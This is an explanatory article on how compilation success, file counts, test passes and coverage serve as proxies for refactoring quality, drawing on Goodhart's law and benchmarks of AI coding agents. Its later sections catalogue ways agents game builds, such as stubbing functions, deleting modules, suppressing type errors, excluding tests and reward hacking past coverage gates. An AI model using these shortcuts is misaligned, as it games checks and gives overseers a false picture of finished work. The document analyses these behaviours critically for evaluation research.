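# Compilation success, file counts and other proxy metrics for refactoring quality

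## What is refactoring meant to preserve, and what can be measured?

Refactoring means changing the internal structure of a program's code without changing its observable behaviour. Observable behaviour is whatever users and other programs can detect when the code runs, including outputs, errors, stored data and side effects such as sending an e-mail. A programmer might split a 300-line function into smaller ones or give a variable a clearer name, and users should notice no difference. Programmers at first used the word loosely, for casual improvements to code. Around 1990 Bill Opdyke and Ralph Johnson set out to catalogue such changes and find out which ones a tool could automate. *Refactoring's Original Sin* (2011), an essay on that history, describes how their work narrowed the word's meaning to transformations that preserve behaviour.

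Many current definitions go back to Martin Fowler, whose 1999 book made refactoring popular. In *Definition Of Refactoring*, Fowler (2004) defines a refactoring (noun) as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and cheaper to modify "without changing its observable behavior". To refactor (verb) is to apply a series of such changes under the same condition. On his website about the technique, Fowler recommends taking steps so small that each is unlikely to go wrong, and keeping the system working after every one. He reserves "restructuring" for reorganisation in general. A migration, which moves code to a new language version, library or language, must also preserve observable behaviour.

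Developers now also give refactoring work to AI coding agents, programs that use language models to edit files and run commands. The target, meaning what one wants from a refactoring, is hard to measure, so people often judge the result by a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. Compilation success and the number of files changed are both proxies.

### A target with two parts

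Refactoring aims to preserve code's behaviour and improve its structure. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) requires both aims when it classifies research on coding agents, so an agent that repeatedly revises code is not necessarily refactoring it.

Preserving behaviour and improving structure need separate measures because each is easy to achieve alone. A tool that returns the code unchanged preserves its behaviour but improves nothing, while one that deletes the whole program removes all duplication and complexity along with the behaviour. If an evaluator averaged the two measures, both tools could receive half the maximum score.

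A structural score can mislead if it is taken partway through a series of refactorings. The Code Whisperer's *What is refactoring?* (2022) treats a single refactoring as a neutral transformation that may or may not improve the design, and the activity as a whole as intended to improve it. That seems right in practice, since a programmer may first move a method somewhere awkward in order to merge it with another one later, and a score taken between those steps would count against her. Behaviour, by contrast, should be preserved at every step under Fowler's method.

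### An invoice that loses a cent

A small invoice program will serve as the running example. The old version rounds the price of each item to whole cents and then adds. Someone refactors it into a version that adds first and rounds once:

```
old:  total = sum(round_to_cents(p) for p in prices)
new:  total = round_to_cents(sum(prices))
```

Suppose a program totals an invoice for three items at 0.335 each, using decimal arithmetic and rounding half a cent up. The old version rounds each price to 0.34 before adding them, which gives 1.02. The new version adds the exact prices to get 1.005, then rounds the total to 1.01.

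Both versions compile. A test with whole-cent prices passes on both, because rounding doesn't change those prices. A test with a single item at 0.335 also passes, since both versions give 0.34. The totals can differ only when an invoice has several prices that include fractions of a cent, and the difference can grow with the number of items. A hundred items at 0.335 come to 34.00 in the old version, which rounds each price, and 33.50 in the new one, which rounds only the total.

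A refactoring takes the old program as its reference, so it should keep the old total even though the new one is closer to the exact sum and may be better. Someone who thinks the old rounding is wrong should change it openly, as a bug fix, so that whoever reconciles the accounts hears about it.

### Where observable behaviour ends

The total on an invoice is observable behaviour by any definition. Other cases are less clear, which The Code Whisperer attributes to three competing meanings of "observable behaviour". The phrase can mean behaviour as seen by one particular observer, by all possible observers together, or by reasonable observers. Fowler very probably means the last.

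Taken literally, the second meaning rules out nearly every change. XP123's *Limits of Refactoring* collects cases in which a harmless-looking edit alters what a program does:

- A program can list the names of its own methods, so renaming a method changes the output.
- A configuration file may refer to a class by name, and the program then fails to find the class after a rename.
- Rewriting 3a + 3b as 3(a + b) can alter the running time, and a program that reads the clock can print something different because of it.
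- A security check may compare a checksum of a script's text, in which case an extra space is enough to break it.

Following all of this strictly would rule out renaming anything or touching code that might affect speed. XP123 calls such limits ridiculous and instead recommends extra care near these boundaries.

Still, users sometimes rely on behaviour that was never guaranteed. Suppose a monitoring script searches a log for the exact wording of an error message. A programmer who rewords the message breaks the script, even though the wording was never documented. Engineers at Google call this Hyrum's Law, the principle that once an interface has enough users, somebody depends on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the contract specifies. Their example is the order in which a program lists the contents of a hash table. Programmers wrote code that relied on this order even though it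 isn't guaranteed. Some language designers responded by randomising it, but other code then used the random order as a crude random-number generator and would break if the randomness were removed.

The Code Whisperer's way out is to define a refactoring as a transformation that preserves enough observable behaviour to satisfy the project community. This matches how programmers work, but it gives an evaluator little to hold on to, because the community can decide after the fact what it cared about. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, a paper on checking whether two programs behave alike, take a stricter line and require a written specification before the comparison starts. It fixes four things:

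- D, the inputs that count;
- O, the observations to compare, which include the return value, exceptions, external effects, changes to objects that the caller can reach, and whether the program terminates;
- Γ, the assumptions about outside services, files and clocks;
- τ, the limits on time and resources.

Two programs are then equivalent if O(old(x)) = O(new(x)) for every input x in D, when both run under Γ and τ. Each observation has its own comparison rule. For example, two numbers may have to match exactly or only within a tolerance.

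In the invoice example, the refactoring's correctness depends on D. The old and new versions are equivalent if D contains only whole-cent prices, but not if it contains prices with three decimals. Judging the refactoring therefore requires knowing what prices the shop charges, which can't be learned from the code alone.

### Why every check is partial

Even with a complete specification, no general procedure can always decide correctly whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. For any program P and any input to it, we can write two new programs. The first prints 0 and stops. The second runs P on that input, discards the result, then prints 0 and stops. The two behave alike exactly when P finishes on that input. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any program finishes on a given input. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936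 that no procedure solves it.

The result means that no tool can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same, so every practical check is limited in some way. Particular pairs can still be decided, and a page of school algebra is enough for the invoice example.

Some verification tools accept only certain programs or certain kinds of change. *HEC* (2025), a paper on verifying code transformations, notes that an earlier checker called PolyCheck handles only affine programs, roughly those whose loop bounds and array positions follow linear formulas. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) presents a tool that moves part of a function into a new helper function and generates a proof that the result is equivalent, which the proof assistant Coq then checks. Such a proof is about as strong as evidence on behaviour gets, but it covers only a narrow class of edits. For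 short functions from real projects, Coq takes a few hundred milliseconds to a second after the tool has translated the code into Coq's language.

Testing works on almost any program that runs, but it is incomplete. Kachroo and colleagues write that tests establish agreement only on the inputs someone executed and the outputs someone compared. Their tool uses language models to predict what each program would do, and it may return "unclear" when the evidence is insufficient for a verdict.

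### Rule-based tools have the same trouble

Programming editors such as Eclipse, IntelliJ IDEA and NetBeans offered automatic refactoring based on fixed rules long before AI agents. For each kind of refactoring, the tool checks preconditions, for example that no class already has the name of the class it is about to create. If the preconditions were complete, the result would always compile and behave as before, but they rarely are. In *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines* (2013), Soares, Gheyi and Massoni reported that developers usually implemented refactorings ad hoc and that even mainstream tools contained critical bugs.

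*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Small Language Models in Detecting Refactoring Bugs* (Gheyi, Ribeiro and Oliveira, 2025) gives the full code for an Eclipse refactoring that changes a program's behavior, although the code compiles before and after. Class A has a method `k` that returns 10. Class B extends A, overrides `k` to return 20, and has a method `m` that calls `super.k()`, the parent class's version of `k`. Calling `m` therefore gives 10. Class C extends B. When the programmer uses Eclipse to push `m` down from B to C, Eclipse moves the method without changing its text. Because the parent class of C is B, `super.k()` now gives 20.

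*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) collects 226 reported bugs from the three editors. In 185 of them, the refactored code did not compile. In the other 41, it compiled but behaved differently, and the paper includes a test for each that passes on the original program and fails on the refactored one. The true share of these silent changes is probably higher than 41 in 226, because the sample includes only bugs that people reported. A compilation error is hard to miss, whereas a wrong figure in a rarely used report may never reach a bug tracker.

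The cases are also small, at 3 to 28 lines of code each, but refactoring tools also fail on larger programs. Gligoric and colleagues, whose work both of these papers cite, applied refactorings to five large open-source Java projects and found 77 bugs in Eclipse. More recently, *Testing Refactoring Engine via Historical Bug Report driven LLM* (Wang, Xu and Tan, 2025) reported 18 new bugs in the then latest versions of Eclipse and IntelliJ IDEA, seven of which the developers had confirmed by the time the paper was submitted.

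A refactoring tool has even less to check against in Python, because many type errors appear only when the faulty code runs. In *Bugs in the Shadows*, Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) attempted 1,152 refactorings of one Python project with the tool Rope and traced the failures to 29 bugs. In one, Rope renames a method called `__lt__` to `compare`. Python calls `__lt__` to evaluate `<`, so the program starts normally, reads its data file and then crashes at the first comparison.

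### The measures in common use

Judging behaviour requires an oracle, which is whatever is used to decide whether an observed output is right. For the invoice, the oracle could be the figure 1.02 that an accountant worked out by hand, or the old program. Liang and colleagues advise recording separately who proposes an input, who determines the expected output and what validates that expectation, since a language model that writes a test may be wrong about the answer. Refactoring has an advantage over writing new code because the old program supplies expected outputs for any input. This requires the old program to still run, which it may not in a migration away from an obsolete system.

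Six measures come up again and again. They start with the record of the edit and end with the behaviour of both versions.

- File count is the number of files that someone changed, created or marked as migrated. Anyone can read it off the project's records without running the program.
- Compilation success means that the compiler accepts the code and produces a program. It does not run that program.
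- Passing tests means that a test suite, a fixed set of runs, gave the expected results. Tests observe actual behaviour, on the inputs that somebody chose.
- Line coverage is the share of code lines that run at least once during the tests. It leaves open whether any test compared the outcome of a line with anything.
- Structural scores are numbers that a tool computes from source code to stand for its maintainability, such as complexity or a count of "code smells", patterns that often go with poor design. They bear on the structural half of the target only.
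- Comparison of old and new outputs means running both versions on the same inputs and looking for differences. With many generated inputs it becomes differential fuzzing.

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues describe earlier tools that choose which refactorings to recommend using metrics "acting as proxy for maintainability", such as the number of code smells removed. They object that these tools ignore the effect on performance. Such a tool could recommend a change that badly slows a program and still report an improvement. Any of the six metrics can similarly improve while the program gets worse when someone works to raise the number, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

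## Why does optimising a proxy separate it from its target?

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how several central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had long moved in step with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart concluded that a pattern in past data tends to break down once people rely on it to control the outcome.

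Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in 1997 to criticise audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell had stated a related law in the 1970s. He wrote that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor.

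Campbell's version adds that targeting a measure also damages the work itself. Thomas and Uminsky cite a study of English hospitals in the 2000s, which had targets for waiting times in emergency departments. According to official figures, hospitals saw 90% of patients in under four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed reported waiting less than four hours. This fits Goodhart's version, because the official figure no longer measured waits accurately. Some hospitals also cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency room, which is closer to the damage Campbell described.

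### Four mechanisms

Neither law explains why optimising a proxy separates it from its target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, but each needs a different response.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a team asks an agent for twenty versions of the same refactoring and keeps the one that passes the most tests. Some of the tests are flaky, so they pass or fail at random on identical code. The winning version is probably good, but it was probably also lucky and will tend to pass fewer tests on the next run. Every inexact measure has this problem. It is also the mildest of the four, as Garrabrant points out in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier essay on which the paper builds. If noise is the only problem, the highest-scoring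 version is still the best one to pick.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. Programmers who compare ten-line functions with three-hundred-line functions may notice that the shorter ones are easier to read. A tool that therefore keeps splitting functions ends up with hundreds of one-line functions, and a reader has to jump between them to follow a single calculation. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons for such failures. The assumed relationship may have been too simple from the start, like a curve that looks straight over a short stretch, or the situation itself may change past some boundary. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation,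 and warns that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not improve the target. In past migrations, a high file count may have gone with a lot of finished work, but a script that adds a comment to every file produces a high count and migrates nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same effect in language models. If informative answers happen to be long, a learned scoring model may reward length, and optimising against it gives longer answers that are no better. *Goodhart Taxonomy* says this mechanism can be recognised because it goes away when one looks for cases with a high proxy value instead of producing them. A manager who searches old records for projects with high file counts will still find the big migrations.

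Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goal. For example, a contractor paid per migrated file might split every large file into three and bill for all of them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An AI agent that is rewarded for a successful build and excludes the failing tests is another example.

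*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this classification on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the original law doesn't seem to have been about the regressional kind. Garrabrant himself regards the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind Goodhart's observation. The second objection seems fair as history, since noise is present before anyone sets a target. But regressional Goodhart is the easiest mechanism to calculate, and the calculation gives a baseline for the worse cases.

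### How much of a measured gain is real

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a simple model:

```
M = G + ξ
```

Here M is the proxy, G is the target and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For a refactoring, G might be the true improvement in maintainability and M a structural score on the same scale.

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that both follow normal distributions with mean zero, so that a refactoring of average quality has G = 0. Their variances are σG² and σξ². An evaluator sees a score of m and wants to know what G to expect. Let

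```
k = σG² / (σG² + σξ²)
```

and look at the quantity G − kM. Its covariance with M is

```
Cov(G − kM, M) = Cov(G, M) − k·Var(M)
               = σG² − k·(σG² + σξ²)
               = 0
```

For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence. Knowing M therefore tells the evaluator nothing about G − kM, whose average stays at zero, and so

```
E[G | M = m] = k·m = m·σG² / (σG² + σξ²)
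```

If the target and the discrepancy have equal variances, k is one half. A refactoring that scores 10 points above average is then expected to be 5 points better than average, with the discrepancy accounting for the other 5. The real share of a measured gain averages 80% if the discrepancy's standard deviation is half the target's, and 10% if it is three times the target's.

The fraction k doesn't depend on m, so a higher score always means a higher expected target, and someone who knows the two variances can discount the score accordingly. *Embedded Agency* recommends this for regressional Goodhart ("just use Bayes").

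The measure gets worse at ranking the very best candidates against each other. El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine how well the measure M and the target G correlate among the top fraction α of candidates by score. For normal distributions, the correlation goes to zero as α shrinks, but extremely slowly. They consider the proxy essentially fine while α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the discrepancy between M and G divided by that of G. With ε = 1/4, that threshold is about the top one in 3,000 candidates.

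### When the discrepancy has a heavy tail

The normal distribution has light tails, so very large values are extremely rare. Adult height is roughly normal, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average. Wealth has a heavy tail, because a few fortunes are far larger than the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main finding is that the severity of Goodhart's law depends largely on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and target.

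In their first example, the target G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its discrepancy from the proxy M follows an exponential distribution. Selecting harder on M improves G up to a point, after which G stays flat while M keeps rising. They call this weak Goodhart because the extra selection is useless but harmless.

With a power-law discrepancy, whose tail is heavier, G rises at first and then falls, eventually back to the average of unselected candidates. This is strong Goodhart. At moderate scores, a high G still helps a candidate get selected. But if M is 1,000 and G can't exceed 1, the discrepancy must be at least 999. Whether G is 0.2 or 0.9 barely changes the chance of an error that large, so the candidates with the most extreme scores have G values close to those of a random draw.

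When the target and the discrepancy both follow power laws, the correlation between proxy and target among top candidates depends on which has the heavier tail. It approaches 1 if the target does, so optimising the proxy works very well, but turns negative if the discrepancy does.

For discrepancies with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction than α ≈ ε can backfire. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and target, the limit is about the top half. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply everywhere. Selection can be much stricter before it backfires if the errors are normally distributed, or if the target has a power-law tail of its own.

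All of this assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case without that assumption, in which the expected target falls without limit as M rises. The discrepancy has mean zero and the same variance for every value of G, so the measure looks unbiased and equally precise throughout. But the discrepancy has its thickest tail where G is worst, so the highest scores come mostly from very bad candidates.

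Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work through two cases of dependence. In the first, G and ξ are normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For large m,

```
E[G | M > m] ≈ m·(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)
```

which reduces to the earlier fraction k when c = 0. They assume that the target varies more than the discrepancy (a > b). Under that assumption the fraction is always positive, and the target keeps rising although its correlation with the proxy among top candidates fades to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. The assumption matters. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.5/2, or −0.25, and every extra point on the proxy goes with a loss of a quarter point on the target. No heavy tail is needed for that.

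Their second case pairs a light-tailed target with a heavy-tailed discrepancy that tends to be large when the target is small. The expected target then shrinks towards zero, its lowest possible value, roughly as (η/m)^(s−1), where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and a larger s means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, this gives about 0.01 for s = 3 and 0.0001 for s = 5. A lighter tail therefore makes the outcome worse, contrary to what one would expect from the independent case. How the discrepancy depends on the target can matter as much as how heavy its tail is.

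Structural scores for refactoring plausibly have the harmful kind of dependence between error and target, where the largest errors occur when the target is lowest. An ordinary edit changes a complexity score a little, and the score may be off by a little. Deleting a whole module can improve the score more than any ordinary edit, but it destroys the behaviour that the module provided. This claim about dependence is inferred from the theorems, not measured. Majka and El-Mhamdi list studies of how often the error has such tails in real applications as future work.

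Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a stronger conclusion from both papers. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because a developer's true goal can't be written as a mathematical function and the tail of the discrepancy is therefore unknown. They want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Their argument is not a proof, and they acknowledge that the results it relies on cover only specific families of distributions. It is also weaker for refactoring than for human preferences in general. If the old program still runs, an evaluator can compare a sample of high-scoring results with it to see how large the gap between proxy and target has become.

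### A thousand attempts to compile

Compilation success is binary, so it has no tail of extreme values. Optimising it can still separate it from refactoring quality, as an example with invented numbers shows.

An agent makes 1,000 attempts at refactoring. Of these, 830 compile, and 590 of those (71%) preserve behaviour. The remaining 170 attempts do not compile, so they preserve nothing. Then someone adds a repair loop, which feeds each compiler error back to the agent and lets it edit the code until the error is gone. All 170 failures now compile. In 50 of them, the agent fixes the real fault and the program becomes correct. In the other 120, it removes the error without fixing the fault, for example by stubbing a function (replacing its body with a placeholder) or deleting the line that caused the error.

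For instance, the compiler may fail to find `round_to_cents` in a compiled version of the invoice program. A proper repair reconnects the existing function. Adding a stub with the same name that returns its input unchanged also lets the program compile, but it stops all rounding.

| | Before the repair loop | After the repair loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Programs that compile | 830 | 1,000 |
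| Of these, preserve behaviour | 590 | 640 |
| Of these, change behaviour | 240 | 360 |
| Share of compiling programs that preserve behaviour | 71% | 64% |

The compile rate, which is the proxy, rose by 17 percentage points, from 83% to 100%, while the target rose by 5, from 59% to 64%. Reporting only the compile rate overstates the improvement more than threefold.

Successful compilation also becomes less informative after the repair loop. Before the loop, 59% of all attempts were right, compared with 71% of those that compiled, and a failed compilation proved that an attempt was wrong. After the loop, every attempt compiles, so a compiling program is no more likely to be right than the overall rate of 64%.

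The loop produced 50 more correct programs, but it also turned 120 visible failures into programs that look finished and are wrong. If a visible failure does no harm beyond the lost attempt, the loop is worthwhile only if a hidden fault does less than about 0.42 times as much harm (50/120) as a correct program does good. That is doubtful for code that calculates invoices. Recording which programs compiled at the first attempt would avoid much of this harm, because reviewers could check the repaired programs first. The repaired programs are correct 29% of the time (50 of 170), compared with 71% for those that compiled at the first attempt.

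### Selecting on a proxy and optimising against it

Suppose the evaluator has no repair loop and discards the 170 programs that fail to compile. She is selecting on the proxy, which doesn't alter any program, and 71% of those she keeps preserve behaviour. If she wants a full thousand, she can request about 205 more attempts and again keep only those that compile. If these attempts are like the first thousand, she ends up with about 711 programs that preserve behaviour.

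The repair loop also delivers 1,000 programs that compile, but only 640 of them are correct. Both methods score 100% on the proxy, so the difference of 71 correct programs comes entirely from how they reached that score. The loop optimises against the proxy because it edits code that fails to compile and accepts any edit that makes it compile. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an intervention, which makes causal Goodhart possible, whereas selection alone does not.

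The comparison makes selection look somewhat better than it is, because real failures tend to cluster on hard tasks, where fresh attempts would probably succeed less than 71% of the time. Selection can also do harm. Picking the best of ten thousand candidates on a graded score can cause the regressional and extremal problems even if nobody changes the code. A yes-or-no measure such as compilation limits that danger, because every program that compiles gets the same score.

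Training an agent by rewarding it whenever its code compiles goes further than a repair loop, because it changes the attempts themselves, including those that would have been right without repair. An agent that learns to stub whatever looks difficult could achieve a perfect compile rate and still fall below the original 590.

### How far a proxy can be pushed

One could reasonably reply that people have to measure something, and that a proxy can stay useful as long as nobody optimises it too hard. Thomas and Uminsky's paper consists largely of cases where metrics went wrong, yet they don't want to abandon metrics. In the invented example, even the crude repair loop increased the number of correct programs.

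The reply has experimental support from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used small artificial worlds, such as grids an agent has to cross, where they could calculate both the true reward and a proxy for it. They drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward and mixed in more and more of the other to get a series of worsening proxies. Then they optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward, which typically either kept rising or peaked and then fell. A fall occurred in 19.3% of the experiments, which Karwowski and colleagues call "common (albeit not universal)". Even when the true reward fell, the agent did not necessarily end up worse than it started.

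They explain the peak geometrically, treating each possible way of behaving as a point inside a solid with flat faces, like a cut gem. The true reward increases steadily in one direction through the solid and the proxy in another. Optimisation moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises too, until the point hits a face. The point must then turn and slide along the surface in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. When the true reward peaks before optimisation ends, it does so at one of these turns. More optimisation pressure means more turns, and a proxy further from the true reward makes a turn that lowers the true reward more likely.

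Something roughly similar happens in the repair loop. Early on, the easiest way to remove a compiler error may well be to fix its cause, by adding a missing import or correcting a type. Once the agent can find no more real fixes, it can raise the compile rate only by stubbing out or deleting code.

One could therefore stop optimising early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that stops before the true reward can start to fall, provided that one knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. In their experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it gave up on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any plausible version of the true reward might fall. If the assumed limit on the angle is too small, the protection can fail completely. A team that caps its repair loop at two rounds makes a similar trade without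 the guarantee, and will lose some genuine repairs along with the stubs.

A better proxy helps too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against a learned reward model and, according to Karwowski and colleagues, found the same rise and fall, though it was less pronounced when the reward model was larger or had more training data. But Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to capture adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the proxy, because the models they tested in 2022 weren't powerful enough to do that. They warned that their curves might no longer hold for models powerful enough to do so.

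## What does a successful build show about behaviour?

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Depending on its settings, a project's build command may download libraries, compile the code, run the tests and pack everything into a file for release. In Maven, a build tool for Java, `mvn compile` compiles the program, while `mvn verify` also runs its tests. Someone who reports that a refactoring builds may mean only that the code compiles or also that it passes its tests, and these are very different evidence about behaviour.

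### What a compiler checks

Every compiler checks syntax, for example that each opening bracket has a closing one. Most also check names, so a call to a function that doesn't exist stops the build. In a language with static types, the compiler checks that each value's type fits its use, so it rejects code that divides a customer's name by two. Rust adds rules about memory ownership. Each value has one owner at a time, and the compiler rejects code that uses a value after its owner has passed it on or released its memory. A C compiler generally accepts such code, and the program may then crash or read whatever now occupies that memory.

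These rules don't determine which value a program produces or the order of its effects. Both versions of the invoice program compile, because a total that is a cent too low is still a number. A shop's program compiles whether it charges a card before or after reserving the goods, and customers will notice the difference only when the goods have run out.

Compilers mostly don't check configuration files or reflection, in which a program looks up its own classes or methods by name while it runs. The compiler treats such a name as ordinary text. Business applications in Java depend heavily on both, because frameworks such as Spring create the parts of a program and connect them at start-up. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) describes moving one data-access class from Spring to a rival framework, Jakarta EE. A three-line interface becomes a 14-line class, settings that Spring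 supplied automatically move into separate files, and some names in the Java code now have to match names in an XML file. Nothing compares those names before the program runs, so a typing error in the XML file doesn't stop compilation.

### Typed, loosely typed and interpreted languages

How much a successful build shows depends on how much checking happens before the program runs. Java, Rust and Go check the types of the whole program at that stage. TypeScript, which is JavaScript with type annotations, lets a programmer switch off the check for a single value or line. Python checks little more than syntax in advance, so Rope's renaming of `__lt__` caused no error until the program ran. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) describes strong, gradual and optional typing as different levels of guardrail for AI-written code.

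The meaning of a compile rate depends on how strict the compiler is. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (Rabbi, Saha and Yang, 2026) examined programs that language models had translated between C, C++, Java, Python and Go. Translations into Python had virtually no errors at the compilation stage. In Java, C and C++, most compilation errors were syntax violations and missing import statements. Go's compiler rejects any unused variable or import, and the models often left some behind when they translated from a more permissive language. An unused variable usually has no effect on what a program does, so a perfect compile rate in Python and a poor one in Go could come from equally good translations.

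Even a strict compiler accepts translated code whose operators behave differently in the new language. The remainder operator `%` takes the sign of the divisor in Python but the sign of the dividend in Java and C, so −7 % 3 is 2 in Python and −1 in Java and C. Python's `round(2.5)` gives 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, while the usual rounding functions in C and Java give 3. A line-by-line translation of the rounding in an invoice program can therefore compile and still produce different totals.

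### Ways to pass a build without doing the work

The repair loop in the invented example made programs compile by stubbing functions or deleting lines. An agent, or a programmer in a hurry, has other options:

- **Deleting a module.** Its errors disappear from the build along with whatever it did for users.
- **Using a catch-all type.** In TypeScript, a value of type `any` may go anywhere without a check.
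- **Silencing the error.** The comment `@ts-expect-error` suppresses TypeScript's type errors on the line that follows it. Sonar's code analysers have a similar comment, `//NOSONAR`, which suppresses every warning on its line, as *CodeCureAgent* (2025) notes.
- **Excluding files or tests.** In Maven, a short entry in `pom.xml`, the file that holds the build settings, is enough.
- **Leaving the target version alone.** A Java 17 compiler can still produce Java 8 code, so a project may build with the new tools and never move to the new version.
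- **Keeping the old program.** In a migration to another language or framework, agents can retain or copy the original implementation to make the tests pass, according to *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such migrations.

The catch-all type looks harmless on the page:

```
const price: number = "0.335";          // the compiler rejects this
const price: number = "0.335" as any;   // the compiler accepts this
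```

In the second line the price is still text, so adding 1 to it gives the text "0.3351" instead of the number 1.335.

Some suppressions are legitimate. *CodeCureAgent* describes an agent that suppresses a warning only after classifying it as a false alarm. *AgenticTyper* (2026) presents a system in which agents add type annotations to old JavaScript projects. If an agent can't remove a type error without changing behaviour, it inserts `@ts-expect-error`. It marks real bugs for human review and gives valid but untypable code a neutral explanation. Annotations should disappear when the compiler turns the code into plain JavaScript, so after each edit the system compares the new output with the original output and warns the agent of any difference. The compiler helps to preserve behaviour here through the code it produces, and only while the agents are just adding types.

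The number of suppressions in a change is therefore also a proxy. A reviewer has to read the reason for each suppression, and an agent under pressure to get the code to build has an incentive to leave those reasons out.

### How often agents bypass type checks

Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, counted such bypasses in pull requests, which are changes proposed to a project's maintainers. They selected 545 type-related requests by AI agents and 269 by humans from a public collection of TypeScript projects. The agents added `any` 2.16 times per request on average, nine times the human average of 0.24. Agents also used more type assertions, which tell the compiler to treat a value as a given type, and more non-null assertions, which tell it that a value is not missing.

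Lee and colleagues conclude that current agents put compilation success ahead of sound types. The counts are consistent with that but don't establish it. The difference is highly statistically significant, but the effect size is small (Cohen's d of 0.32), which suggests that the two groups overlap a lot and that some requests with very many `any`s may pull the average up. The averages are also per request, not per line, so they would rise if agents submit longer changes. The agents also differ. GitHub Copilot removed more `any`s than it added, while Cursor added about 2.5 for each one it removed.

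Maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' requests and only 25.3% of the humans', despite the extra bypasses in the agents' code. But they also rejected 42.6% of the agents' requests and only 2.6% of the humans'. If all four figures describe the same requests, about 72% of the human ones had no decision yet, and among the decided ones maintainers accepted roughly 91% from humans and 52% from agents. These results give little reason to think that reviewers prefer the agents' code.

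### FreshBrew's three gates

*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a successful build overstates the success of a migration by asking AI agents to move 228 Java 8 projects to Java 17 or 21. The researchers started with the 30,000 most popular Maven projects on GitHub, of which 6,554 built and passed their tests on Java 8. They excluded projects that already built on Java 17, which left 1,746, and then required at least 50% line coverage and a permissive licence, which left 228.

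A migration counts as a success only if it passes three gates:

1. The project compiles on the new Java version.
2. All the original tests pass without modification.
3. Line coverage falls by at most 5 percentage points from the Java 8 baseline.

The coverage gate is meant to catch reward hacking, raising the measured score without doing the intended task. If an agent disables a failing test, the lines that only that test ran no longer count as covered.

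May and colleagues chose the 5-point limit after auditing 50 migration attempts and classifying them as legitimate refactoring or reward hacking. Coverage fell by less than 2.5 points in the legitimate attempts, and every fall of more than 5 points came from reward hacking. However, many reward-hacking attempts also stayed within the limit and couldn't be distinguished from legitimate refactoring by coverage alone, so the success rates are probably too high.

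Test coverage can stay the same after a large deletion. May and colleagues expect coverage to fall when an agent deletes a module to get rid of build errors, but coverage is a percentage, so the result depends on how much of the module the tests ran. Suppose the tests run 800 of a project's 1,000 lines. An agent deletes a module of 200 lines, of which the tests ran 160, and deletes its tests too. The remaining tests run 640 of 800 lines, so coverage is still 80%.

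For Java 17, the results were as follows, in order of compile rate. The last column is calculated from the others.

| | Compiles | Tests also pass | Coverage also holds | Successes as a share of projects that compile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 34.2% | 30.9% | 48% |
| Qwen3 | 59.2% | 18.0% | 15.9% | 27% |
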